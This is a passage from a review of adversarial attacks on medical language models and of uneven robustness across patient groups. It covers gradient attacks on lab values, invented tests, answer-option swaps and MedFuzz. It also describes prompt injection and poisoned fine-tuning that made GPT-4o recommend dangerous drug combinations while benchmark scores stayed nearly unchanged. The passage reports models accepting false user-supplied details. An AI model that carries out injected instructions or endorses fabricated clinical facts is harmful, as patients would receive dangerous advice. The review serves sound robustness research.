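# Adversarial changes to clinical text and lab values in medical language models, and unequal robustness across patient groups

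## What counts as an adversarial change, and how robustness is compared between patient groups

A medical language model is a language model that people use on clinical text, whether a general-purpose system such as GPT-4o or one trained further on medical data. It takes in a doctor's note, a patient's message or a set of laboratory results and returns text such as a likely diagnosis, a test to order or an answer to the patient's question. Small changes to the input can change the output, sometimes for no good medical reason. Some input changes are accidents, such as a mistyped drug name, while others come from a person who wants the model to give a wrong answer.

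Researchers ask whether such a change can alter the model's answer, whether an attacker can steer the answer to a chosen conclusion, and whether either happens more often for some patient groups than for others. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, because a model whose answers change easily may still be hard to steer, and one that is easy to steer may be equally so for all patient groups.

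### From a note to an answer

A program called a tokenizer cuts the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A result such as "troponin 0.9 ng/mL" becomes a handful of tokens, often with the number itself in pieces. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At every layer it recomputes each token's list from the lists of the tokens before it, so the numbers for "pain" come out differently in "reports chest pain" and "denies chest pain". The numbers at a given layer are the model's internal representation of the note, also known as its hidden state or activation. (An embedding is likewise a list of numbers that stands for a text, though researchers sometimes compute it with a different model from the one under test.)

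The model uses the output of its last layer to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score.

Suppose a model chooses between "urgent" and "not urgent" for each note. For most notes, one answer scores clearly higher than the other. The decision boundary is the surface where the two scores are equal, and changing a note enough to cross it changes the model's answer.

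Real representations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two to show the geometry. A note's representation is the pair (a, b), and the model answers "urgent" whenever 4a + b is greater than 10. A note at (2, 3) scores 11, so the answer is "urgent". An edit that lowers a by 0.3 reduces the score to 9.8 and flips the answer. An edit that lowers b by 0.9 moves the note three times as far, but the score is still 10.1 and the answer stays "urgent". An edit that raises a by 1 and lowers b by 4 moves the note more than four units without changing the score, because it runs parallel to the boundary. The shortest shift that flips the answer is about 0.24 units, perpendicular to the boundary.

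Whether a shift crosses the boundary therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. Only about one in five shifts of length 0.3 from this note crosses it, but a person who knows the formula can find one that does every time. This gap widens as the number of dimensions grows. With thousands of dimensions, a random shift runs almost parallel to the boundary and almost never crosses it.

A perturbation is any change to the input, such as a replaced word, a removed finding or a shifted laboratory value. It is adversarial if someone searched for it or chose it because it makes the model err. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the resulting adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. A targeted attack is meant to produce one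 particular wrong conclusion, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong conclusion. The two are equivalent when there are only two possible answers, because only one is wrong. When there are twenty candidate diagnoses, a high success rate for untargeted attacks is weak evidence that anyone could obtain the diagnosis they wanted.

How an attacker searches depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate which direction leads to the decision boundary. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, though Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. The search is harder for text than for images, because an attacker can brighten a pixel by any tiny amount, but no word lies halfway between "stable" and "unstable", and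 the edited text has to keep the original meaning. Laboratory values are an intermediate case because they can be changed in small steps, such as a potassium of 5.1 to 5.2, without anyone noticing.

A changed answer counts against the model only when the edit leaves the correct answer the same. If an edit deletes the only finding that pointed to a heart attack, a different answer may be correct.

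### Who would change the input, and why

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, found motives for such attacks in how Americans pay for health care. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Payment often depends on the diagnostic code that a provider records, and some providers already "upcode", or choose the codes that bring in the most money. Insurers spend heavily on catching them. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for certain diagnoses, so that anyone who could covertly influence the algorithm could influence the payment.

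In their examples, a dermatologist paid per procedure could alter photographs of moles so that the software always recommends surgery. An insurer that has to cover eye surgery after a positive scan could alter mildly positive scans to pay for fewer operations. A company running a cancer trial could get a good result by altering the images that software uses to measure tumours. In each case the attacker would do best to pick borderline patients, because specialists already disagree about them and a reviewer would struggle to prove that anything was wrong.

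The scenarios were hypothetical, but the technical part was not. Finlayson and colleagues built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, with accuracies between 88% and 95%. Changes that a human could not see brought all three to 0% when the attackers had full access. When they prepared the changes on a separately trained copy and carried them over, accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 38%. All of these were image models. For text they offered only an analogy, though a disturbing one: a provider could choose words or billing codes that are each truthful and that together produce an unusually high payment. Nobody would have to write anything false. (Another group attacked laboratory values in the same year.)

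Accidental typing errors, speech-recognition errors and missing results differ from adversarial changes because nobody picks them for their effect on the model. Vassilev and colleagues exclude non-adversarial failures from their taxonomy. The same misspelt drug name can be a slip or the most effective of 500 misspellings that an attacker tried. A test with random typing errors estimates how often ordinary mistakes change an answer, while a test that searches for the worst typing error estimates what a determined person could achieve. In the two-number example, those figures were one in five and certainty, so it makes little sense to quote one as the other.

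Accidents can also falsify or remove information. If dictation software writes "hypertension" where the doctor said "hypotension", the note is false, and if the laboratory loses a blood sample, the potassium level is unknown. The model's answer may reasonably change in such cases, so it is more useful to check whether its output flags the contradiction or the missing result.

### Edited notes, malicious instructions and poisoned training data

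The attacks described so far change the patient's data. An attacker can also cause a harmful answer without changing the case, in at least two ways. In prompt injection, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the model's training data, so the model is compromised before it is used on any patient.

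Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested malicious prompts and poisoned training data on the same tasks. They used about 200 test notes from MIMIC-III, which contains de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Adding a malicious instruction to the prompt cut GPT-4o's vaccination recommendations from 88% of patients to 6% and raised its recommendations of dangerous drug combinations from 1% to 61%. Fine-tuning (further training) on poisoned examples had a similar effect, with rates of 20% for vaccination and 60% for the drug combinations. The poisoned models were hard to recognise from their general performance. On MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, the model with poisoned vaccine data scored 79%, against 82% for its clean counterpart, and the poisoned and clean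 models for the drug task scored within a point of each other.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) reported in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* that prompt injection succeeded against commercial models in 94.4% of 108 simulated medical-advice dialogues.

One reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues objected to calling malicious instructions adversarial attacks, according to Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*. The reviewer considered them merely improper prompting with conflicting instructions, and argued that the term usually refers to imperceptible variations in a model's input. The experiments also ran through an ordinary programming interface, the reviewer added, where whoever sends the prompt can see it. Yang and colleagues replied that the developer of a customised chatbot writes a prompt that its users never see, that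 their set-up reproduced this mechanism, and that other researchers already used the term in their sense. The reviewer accepted the point about customised chatbots but still wanted the abstract and title to name the methods. Yang and colleagues changed the abstract but declined to change the title, which was then *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine*, although the published title does name both methods.

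Imperceptibility seems a poor test for text, since a reader can see any replaced word. Yang and colleagues' own definition, an alteration that makes a model produce the output an attacker wants, covers what they did. But as the reviewer noticed, the prompt experiment left the patient notes unchanged, so it shows that models carry out harmful instructions, not how near any patient's case lies to a decision boundary. The experiment also does not fit neatly under the definition of prompt injection above, because the malicious text sits where the trusted developer's instructions normally go. Experiments that change the case itself bear most directly on comparisons between patient groups.

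### The flip rate and the robustness gap

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of cases whose answer changes after a perturbation. For a group of patients G:

flip rate(G) = (cases in G whose answer changes) / (all cases in G)

The robustness gap between groups A and B under the same perturbation is the difference:

robustness gap(A, B) = flip rate(A) − flip rate(B)

Some researchers instead compute the accuracy lost in each group (accuracy before − accuracy after), then subtract one group's loss from the other's. This can give a different result from comparing flip rates, because a model can change many answers while losing little accuracy. Suppose a perturbation changes 30 answers among 200 patients, a flip rate of 15%. If 18 of those answers go from right to wrong, 8 from wrong to right, and 4 from one wrong answer to another, accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points.

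The idea of comparing groups in this way comes from work on images. In *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020, which appeared at a conference in 2021), Nanda, Dooley and colleagues believed they were the first to show that subgroups of a population can differ in robustness in a way that leads to unfairness. Their argument starts from a drawing in which a line separates two classes of points without error, and the points also belong to two subgroups, round and cross. An attacker who can move any point by a small fixed distance can push 70% of the round points over the line but only 30% of the crosses. A different line is also 100% accurate but exposes 30% of each subgroup. An audit that checked only accuracy would rate the two lines as equally good.

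Let d be a case's distance from the nearest decision boundary and t the distance an attacker can move it. Nanda and colleagues took the correctly classified cases and defined:

robustness bias(G, t) = | share of G with d > t − share of everyone else with d > t |

A group whose cases lie nearer the boundary has fewer members beyond t, and so more of them flip under the same change.

The boundary of a deep network is too convoluted to measure d directly, so Nanda and colleagues estimated it from above and below. The length of a successful attack gives an upper limit. Randomized smoothing, which averages the classifier's output over noisy copies of an image, gives a radius within which the smoothed classifier's answer very probably holds. They checked these estimates against a simple model for which exact distances are available, across 151 ways of singling out a group. Each of their two attack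 methods agreed with the exact calculation on whether the group was better or worse off in 125 of the 151 cases. Smoothing agreed in 101, only modestly better than the 75 or so expected by chance.

Nanda and colleagues trained networks to predict age groups from the face photographs in the UTKFace dataset. Predictions for people labeled Black in the dataset were less robust than those for others in every network, and predictions for people labeled Asian were more robust. The robustness ranking of some age groups changed from one network to the next. They concluded that the gap depends partly on the data and partly on which model developers train. They also called age prediction from faces a flawed task and used it only as an illustration.

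Clinical text has no obvious counterpart to the distance t. Experimenters usually apply the same kind of edit to every note. One group's predictions can then flip more often because its cases lie nearer the boundary, or because the edit moves them farther. For example, one misspelt word is a much larger part of a two-line message than of a three-page discharge summary. Flip rates alone cannot separate these two explanations.

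### What can imitate a gap

A measured gap can also appear when the model handles comparable cases from both groups in the same way. The usual culprits are:

- small samples
- harder cases in one group
- different base rates, meaning that the condition is more common in one group
- run-to-run variation, meaning that the model changes its answer when the identical input is repeated

Small samples produce gaps by chance and hide real ones. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) first tested four models on six pain cases, each under eight combinations of race and sex. No difference was significant after correction for the number of tests, but for opioid decisions they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Their larger study made 1,386 comparisons, and none was significant after correction. Without correction,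 about 69 would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if no model treated any group differently.

Harder cases are a subtler problem, because a hard case is more or less by definition one near the model's decision boundary. If a hospital's older patients have more ambiguous illnesses, the model's answers for them will flip more often, and they will bear the consequences. But this does not show that the model would treat the same case differently if the patient were younger. Whether the gap counts as a real difference in robustness depends on whether the question is about the service patients receive or the model's use of age.

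A gap in robustness between groups can arise only because a disease is more common in one of them. Suppose a perturbation flips the model's answer for 20% of patients with the disease and 5% of patients without it, in every group. In group A, 40% have the disease, so the flip rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. In group B, 10% have it, so the flip rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%. The gap is 4.5 points, although the model is equally robust across the two groups when patients with the same disease status are compared.

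In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this point for measures such as accuracy. Even a model that predicts as well as the data allow for every group will not, in general, perform equally well across groups whose patients differ. They propose reweighting the whole population to resemble the group in some respect, such as its symptoms or its rate of disease, and then comparing the group with that reweighted population. If the difference in performance disappears, it was due to the patient mix.

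The choice of what to reweight depends on assumptions about why the groups differ. For instance, matching on disease is guaranteed to work only if the disease looks the same in both groups and the model has no access to group membership. Clinical notes routinely state age and sex, so the second condition does not hold for groups defined by them. Reweighting also cannot always separate an unavoidable difference from the effect of a badly fitted model. The same reasoning should apply to flip rates, which are also averages over cases, but Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated and census data, not on clinical text.

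Run-to-run variation affects every flip rate. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which medical models answered the same 1,273 MedQA questions ten times. One of them, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, answered 88% of the questions consistently at a temperature of 0.3 but only 60% at 0.7. Its average accuracy fell only from 72% to 70%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the instability.

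Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the same thing for clinical decisions. They ran sixteen synthetic vignettes (short written patient cases) ten times each without changing a word. Their main model's decisions differed in 8.7% of paired comparisons. The rate was lowest for escalation to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for caution about controlled substances (17.9%), for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Sample size mattered here too, as an earlier pass with only four vignettes had put the main model's rate at 13.6%. Setting the temperature to 0 removed the differences in three of four models on the researchers' own machine, but a model on a commercial server still varied.

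If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9, and zero when the model always gives the same answer. Most disagreement therefore comes from contested cases, where p is closer to 0.5. In the main model, 75 of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision got the same answer in all ten runs, and the other 21 produced all the variation. A group with more contested cases will show a higher flip rate even when the inputs are unedited.

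The obvious correction is to subtract the run-to-run rate, but Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this is less informative than it looks. For a yes-or-no decision on a single case:

expected flip rate = average run-to-run rate of the two versions + (change in p)²

Because the last term is squared, an edit that shifts the probability of an answer by 10 percentage points adds only 1 point to the flip rate. So a flip rate no higher than the run-to-run rate is poor evidence that the edit had no effect. Comparing the number of flips in each direction is more sensitive. If an edit has no effect, changes from yes to no should be about as common as changes from no to yes, and McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance is larger than chance would explain. The test can still miss an edit that shifts answers toward yes for some patients and toward no for an equal number of others.

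## Altered and invented laboratory results

Laboratory values can change in small steps, so they are a natural target for methods that researchers first developed on images. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) tried such methods on a neural network that predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. The network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes measurements hour by hour and carries a running summary forward. It was not a language model and could not read notes or write answers.

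The 37,559 series came from MIMIC-III, and each held six vital signs and 13 laboratory values for each of 48 hours, or 912 numbers. Sun and colleagues rescaled every measurement so that its lowest value in the data became 0 and its highest became 1. About 11% of the series ended in death. The network identified 81% of the deaths, but only 41% of the patients it flagged died.

### How the attack searches for a change

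Sun and colleagues started from a record X that the network classified correctly and looked for an altered record X′ that minimises

max(score of the original answer − score of the wrong answer, −κ) + λ × (sum of the absolute changes)

The scores are the network's raw outputs for "survives" and "dies". While the network gives its original answer, their difference is positive, and lowering it moves the record toward the decision boundary. The constant κ sets how far past the boundary the attack tries to push the record. Attackers who want small changes usually set κ to 0, so that going further past the boundary doesn't improve the attack's objective.

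The rest of the formula penalizes edits to the record. It adds up the size of every change, across all tests and hours, and multiplies the total by λ. A higher λ makes the attack alter the record less.

At each step of the search, the attacker computes a gradient. It gives the direction in which to change each of the 912 numbers to narrow the gap between the scores, and how quickly the gap would narrow. The attacker shifts the record slightly in that direction, then returns any number whose total change is smaller than λ to its original value and shrinks the other changes by λ. If λ is 0.02, for example, a change of 0.015 disappears and a change of 0.10 becomes 0.08. The search stops once the answer flips. This is a white-box attack because it needs the gradient.

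Sun and colleagues decided against spreading tiny changes over the whole record, as image attacks often do. This would have made each change smaller, but changing everything at once can alter the patient's disease. An attack that adds both hypertension and heart failure to the record of someone who had neither effectively describes a new heart patient. They were also mainly trying to find the measurements where a small error would do the most damage, so that staff could take more care with them, and an attack that changes all 912 numbers would not identify those measurements.

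They therefore ran the search with several values of λ and kept, for each patient, the successful record with the lowest value of

√((largest change)² + 2 × (share of numbers changed)²)

An attack that changes 3% of the numbers by at most 0.15 scores about 0.16. An attack that changes every number by 0.01 scores much worse, at 1.41, even though a doctor would be less likely to notice it.

### Which patients and measurements flipped

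Among patients whom the network correctly expected to survive, the attack flipped more than half of the predictions by changing roughly 27 of the 912 numbers in the record (about 3%), each by at most 0.15. Making a patient who had died look like a survivor was harder. Sun and colleagues repeat the figure in their conclusion without saying which direction it applies to, an important omission because missing a dying patient is probably the worse error. Because the network predicted only survival or death, the experiment also cannot show how hard it would be to steer a model toward one diagnosis among many.

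The attack mostly altered values from recent hours, which fits a network that gradually forgets earlier inputs. The same change could also have opposite effects at different hours. In the two patients whom Sun and colleagues examined closely, raising the recorded sodium some hours before the prediction pushed the model toward predicting survival, while raising it in the final hour could push the model toward predicting death.

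To rank the measurements, they scored each one's susceptibility. For every hour, they multiplied the share of patients whose measurement the attack changed by the largest change it made in any patient, then added up the 48 hourly results. When the attack pushed the prediction toward "dies", sodium scored highest (0.64), followed by arterial carbon dioxide (0.61), bicarbonate (0.57) and glucose (0.51). The scores varied by about 0.13 across five repetitions, so the order of these four is unreliable. When the attack pushed toward "survives", creatinine, a marker of kidney function, scored 1.95 and sodium 1.48, well ahead of lactate at 0.72, which had ranked sixteenth of 19 in the other direction. Body temperature ranked near the bottom in both.

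"Susceptibility" is a slightly misleading name for this score. Creatinine's score is three times the highest score in the other direction, even though the attack was harder in creatinine's direction. Large changes raise the score, and the attack makes large changes when small ones fail. A high score therefore shows where the attack concentrated its changes, but not that a tiny error in that test would have been enough.

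One individual result is also odd. For a patient expected to survive, the successful attack raised carbon dioxide and lowered sodium and creatinine. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, so lowering it should usually make survival look more likely. The network may have learned that very low creatinine can reflect wasted muscle, or it may have learned a quirk of the data. Sun and colleagues suggested that hospitals could use the scores to decide how often to repeat expensive tests. That seems premature, because the scores describe one network and another might depend on different measurements.

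### Whether a doctor would notice

Sun and colleagues report the changes on the rescaled 0-to-1 scale, so converting 0.15 to clinical units takes some assumptions. Their data cleaning limits how large the change can be. They replaced any value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the values (the interquartile range is the width of that middle half). The remaining values span at most 4 interquartile ranges, so a change of 0.15 is at most 0.6 of an interquartile range.

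Suppose the middle half of the sodium values ran from 136 to 141 mmol/L. The interquartile range is then 5, the remaining values span at most 20, and a change of 0.15 is at most 3 mmol/L. Doctors usually treat about 135 to 145 as normal, so a change from 138 to 141 would not stand out. A change from 136 to 133 would be flagged as low, but few doctors would change their view of whether the patient will live.

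Creatinine comes out differently. If its middle half ran from 0.7 to 1.5 mg/dL, the cleaning would remove everything above 2.7, and 0.15 would be about 0.4 mg/dL. A rise of 0.3 within 48 hours is enough to diagnose acute kidney injury. So a change of the same normalised size could be trivial for sodium and a new diagnosis for creatinine. (Under these assumptions the cleaning would also discard a creatinine of 5, which is exactly the kind of value that tells a doctor a patient is in trouble.)

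A change can also be detectable because it contradicts the rest of the record. Carbon dioxide, bicarbonate and pH are chemically linked. With bicarbonate at 24 mmol/L, for example, raising carbon dioxide from 40 to 46 mmHg should lower the pH from 7.40 to about 7.34. The attack's formula does not enforce this relationship, so an altered record could contain blood gas values that no patient could have, and a simple program could detect them.

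Many of the 912 numbers are not test results, which also makes the experiment a less realistic model of fraud. Hospitals don't measure albumin every hour, so Sun and colleagues filled the gaps with the patient's own average. Someone with access to the laboratory system could alter a real result, which would shift the average and every gap it fills, but they could not alter the filled-in value for hour 47 alone. The experiment is better evidence that many surviving patients lie close to this network's decision boundary than that someone at a hospital terminal could change the network's predictions for them.

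Numerical inputs have one advantage over text for comparing patient groups, because they allow researchers to estimate each patient's distance from the model's decision boundary, as Nanda and colleagues did for faces. However, Sun and colleagues did not compare groups, and their 19 inputs did not include age, sex or race.

### Tests and diseases that do not exist

Because language models take text as input, an attacker can add a laboratory test that does not exist. Mahmud Omar and other researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested this in an experiment published in Communications Medicine in August 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up term, such as a disease, a symptom or a test. They gave the cases to the models once without guidance and once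 with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate.

*AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (Medical Economics, 2025) describes a test of six models on 300 vignettes designed by physicians. The researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. The word normally refers to something the model makes up, but here the user made it up first. A response passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or left it out.

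Without the warning, the models failed in 66% of cases on average. A distilled version of DeepSeek did worst, failing in more than 80%. GPT-4o did best at 53%, although Medical Economics also gives 50% as the lowest rate across models. The warning cut the average by a third, to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate to 23%. One of the senior researchers described this as cutting the errors "nearly in half", which overstates the fall in the average. Lowering the temperature made little difference, so randomness in word choice was probably not the main cause.

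*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes the experiment among those that do not mimic real-world use because of "Intentional Misrepresentation". This is a weak objection to the experiment as a test of attacks, because attackers misrepresent things intentionally. However, the 66% figure is a poor estimate of how often ordinary mistakes would mislead a model. Medical Economics points out that a typing error, an error copied forward from an old note or a misheard symptom could also give a model false information, but dictation software seldom produces an entire fictional syndrome.

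The figures from Omar's team and from Sun and colleagues should not be compared directly, because the two experiments used different attacks and counted different outcomes. Sun and colleagues shifted real numbers, using the network's gradients to find a separate change for each patient, and counted a success when the prediction reversed. Omar's team added a false statement in words, without searching for the most damaging one or needing access to any model's internals. They counted a failure when a model treated the invented test as real, even if its diagnosis would have been the same without it. The 66% therefore measures how often models accepted the invented test, not how often it changed their diagnoses, and it does not show whether an attacker could use an invented test to obtain a diagnosis of their choice.

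### Results on newer models

In *New Model, Old Risks?*, the same researchers (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning prompt, its rate fell to 7.67%, versus 23% for GPT-4o.

The size of that drop suggests that GPT-5 often had the knowledge to avoid the invented term but did not use it without a warning. If so, the problem is less a lack of medical knowledge than a tendency to accept what the user says. But the warning could also work by making the model more likely to reject any term, including real ones. Researchers could check this by including real but rare tests and counting how often the warned model rejects them. A hospital would need that number before adding such a warning to every prompt.

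In February 2026 the Mount Sinai researchers published a larger experiment with nine models and more than a million prompts. Part of it used real MIMIC discharge summaries, each with one fabricated recommendation added. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a note telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe their symptoms. Several models accepted this advice. The experiment extends the finding from invented cases to real notes, but the fabricated additions were bad advice, not laboratory results.

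A separate team, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), presented *MHB*, a benchmark of 4,695 cases with traps that include nonexistent drugs, diseases and tests. In one case, a man with a history of oesophageal cancer has blood in his urine, and the question asks for his tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist. Across all types of trap, the six models, all from 2025, failed 29.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 59.0% (Qwen3) of the grading criteria. In the benchmark's patient conversations, nonexistent entities were among the traps that models failed most consistently.

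These percentages are not comparable with those from Mount Sinai because they count grading criteria, and each case has about four. In the CRHI example, one criterion requires the answer to discuss kidney function. A model that correctly rejected the fake index but did not discuss kidney function would still lose a third of the marks, and the benchmark would record the omission as hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the traps and DeepSeek-R1 graded the answers, and both were among the six models tested. Sixty physicians checked the cases and grading criteria, which does more to address possible bias from Gemini's writing than from DeepSeek's grading.

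Neither the original experiment nor MHB separates harmless from dangerous credulity. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, try to do so for orthodontics. They gave five models 100 questions, 45 of which named something that does not exist, and graded the answers by what a clinician acting on them would do. Clinically consequential errors appeared in 26.7% of the answers to questions with an invented element and in 1.8% of the others. The second figure is a baseline, and the gap is much too wide to be explained by the models' ordinary error rate. However, orthodontics is a narrow field in which a wrong answer rarely leads to an emergency.

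Warnings also seem to reduce other errors, though by less. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another Mount Sinai-led experiment, in which brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, with the rate falling in 19 of them.

### False values that look real

A model can in principle detect an invented test because the test does not exist. It can't detect a false sodium of 133 this way, because the value looks the same as a real one. A warning that the input may contain errors doesn't identify which value is wrong.

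Invented symptoms that sound real raise the same difficulty. In one case from *MedDialBench* (2026), which tests models on simulated patients, the patient has neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigidity and confusion. The patient also invents a pounding headache, neck pain and watery stools. Four of the five models playing the doctor diagnosed meningitis. Fever, headache and neck pain are the textbook signs of meningitis, so a human doctor who heard the same story might well have made the same diagnosis. The case shows the need to ask which drugs a patient takes more than it shows that the models are fragile.

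Physiologically impossible values are easier to judge, because a competent reader should reject them. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, used an automated attacker that could add impossible measurements, distracting stories and misleading cues to 192 open-ended health cases. The attacker picked a criterion that the model's first answer had met, such as sending the patient to the emergency department, and tried to make the model violate it. It succeeded 76% of the time on average against six leading models. This comes closer to steering than the invented-test experiments do, since the attacker chose in advance which part of the answer to break. The 76% pools all three tools, so it is not a failure rate for impossible values alone.

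Other researchers make smaller, more controlled changes. *DeVisE* (2025) replaces one vital sign or demographic detail at a time in hospital admission notes, and other experiments shift the numbers in a note by 5 to 15% or remove laboratory values. A model may also mishandle a number that nobody has altered. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) uses 1,624 test items to check whether models process the same measurements correctly in each of three formats. If a model's answer depends on the format, some of the flips that follow a changed value may come more from how the model reads the number than from how it judges the patient.

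Sun and colleagues' gradient method does not apply directly to a language model, because the model receives numbers as tokens. An attacker changing a single test result hardly needs the method, since trying every whole-number sodium value from 130 to 146 takes 17 queries. Trying every combination of three tests with 17 values each takes 4,913 queries, and at that point a more efficient search becomes useful.

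## Reworded and altered medical exam questions

Exam questions come with an answer key, so a program can alter thousands of them and count the errors without asking a doctor about each one. The program can also easily search for a change that causes an error, by starting with a question the model answered correctly and trying one change after another until the model answers wrongly. But an error counts against the model only if the answer in the key is still correct after the change.

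### Swapping one of the wrong options

The smallest change replaces one of the wrong answers and leaves the patient description as it was. In *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) took replacements from lists of about 2,300 approved drugs and 9,800 diseases. They always replaced a name with another of the same type, drug or disease, so the options still seemed to belong together. The attack is black-box, since it uses only the model's answers.

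Trying every disease would take thousands of queries per question, so Xian and colleagues used embeddings to decide which names to try first. These came from a separate model, in most tests one trained on medical vocabulary. The distance between a candidate name and the correct answer is

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their two embeddings

which is small for names with related meanings. The attack then draws a replacement at random, with

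probability of a name = distanceⁿ / (sum of distanceⁿ over all names)

When n is 0, every name is equally likely. A negative n favours names close to the correct answer, and a positive n favours distant ones. At n = −10, a name at distance 0.5 is about six times as likely as a name at distance 0.6, and at n = 10 the odds reverse. Xian and colleagues tried many values of n and reported only the best negative and best positive ones, so their comparison with random replacement is somewhat biased in the method's favour.

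In the main example, a 50-year-old woman develops a severe headache and vomiting after a wine tasting. She takes phenelzine, an antidepressant that can dangerously raise blood pressure when combined with some foods and drinks. The question asks what is most likely to be elevated, and the options are serum creatinine, temperature, creatine phosphokinase (a muscle enzyme) and blood pressure. The model correctly chose blood pressure. When the attack replaced creatine phosphokinase with parathyroid hormone and left the patient's description unchanged, the model answered incorrectly.

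However, she also has a significant vitamin D deficiency, which commonly raises parathyroid hormone. Blood pressure is still the better answer because it explains why she came in, but the new option is not clearly wrong. A human examiner would probably have rejected that option.

This problem is probably worst for names close to the correct answer. The method takes the correct answer off the list, but not broader terms or near-equivalents. Xian and colleagues mention "diabetes" as a replacement that can fool a model when the correct answer is type 2 diabetes, but a model that picks it is more vague than wrong. The distant names that fooled models were mostly obscure, such as technetium Tc 99m exametazime (a radioactive tracer for scans) and rare chromosome deletion syndromes, and the same few names fooled many models. These options are clearly wrong despite being obscure, so picking them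 is better evidence of fragility.

They are also less affected by the choice of distance. On MedQA disease questions, a single attempt against GPT-3.5 succeeded 8.6% of the time with a random replacement, 8.8% with a distant name and 11.5% with a close name. The number of attempts mattered more. Against MedAlpaca-7B, a small medical model, on disease questions from Indian medical exams, going from one attempt to eight raised the success rate from 14.8% to 29.8% with random replacements and from 19.1% to 43.9% with close names.

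If each of the eight random tries had an independent 14.8% chance of causing a failure, about 72% of the questions would have failed. The actual figure is less than half of that, so the failures must be concentrated in a minority of vulnerable questions. Some models also had low accuracy before the attack. Flan-T5-xl, which had the highest eight-try failure rate (61.7%), originally answered only 26% of those four-option questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing.

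Real clinical notes don't come with a list of wrong diagnoses, so nobody could use this attack on hospital records. It measures how strongly a model favors the correct answer over a wrong one.

### Adding misleading details about the patient

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) instead used one language model to search for changes to the patient's story that would mislead another. The name comes from fuzzing, which tests software with unexpected input. The guidelines for US medical licensing exams forbid question writers from using stereotypes about a patient's background to suggest a wrong answer. Clinical notes follow no such rule, so a model's exam score may not show how it would handle a note full of irrelevant social detail.

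The search works as follows:

1. The target model answers a question, explains its reasoning and rates its confidence in each option from 1 to 5.
2. If the answer is correct, the attacker model (GPT-4) receives the question, the correct answer and everything the target wrote. It drafts a plan and adds details about the patient that should favour a wrong option.
3. The target answers the new version, with no memory of earlier ones.
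4. If it is still correct, the attacker analyses why the attempt failed and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

The attacker's instructions forbid it from changing the correct answer or adding real medical evidence for a wrong one. It uses the confidence ratings to judge whether an attempt came close to succeeding, as a crude substitute for the gradient in a white-box attack.

Microsoft Research's web article about the experiment, *MedFuzz*, gives the accuracy of seven models on MedQA as the attacks accumulate. The last column divides each model's loss in accuracy by its starting accuracy.

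| Target model | Before | After 1 attack | After 4 attacks | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 62.2% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 66.2% | 24% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.9% | 66.4% | 48.4% | 38% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 26% |
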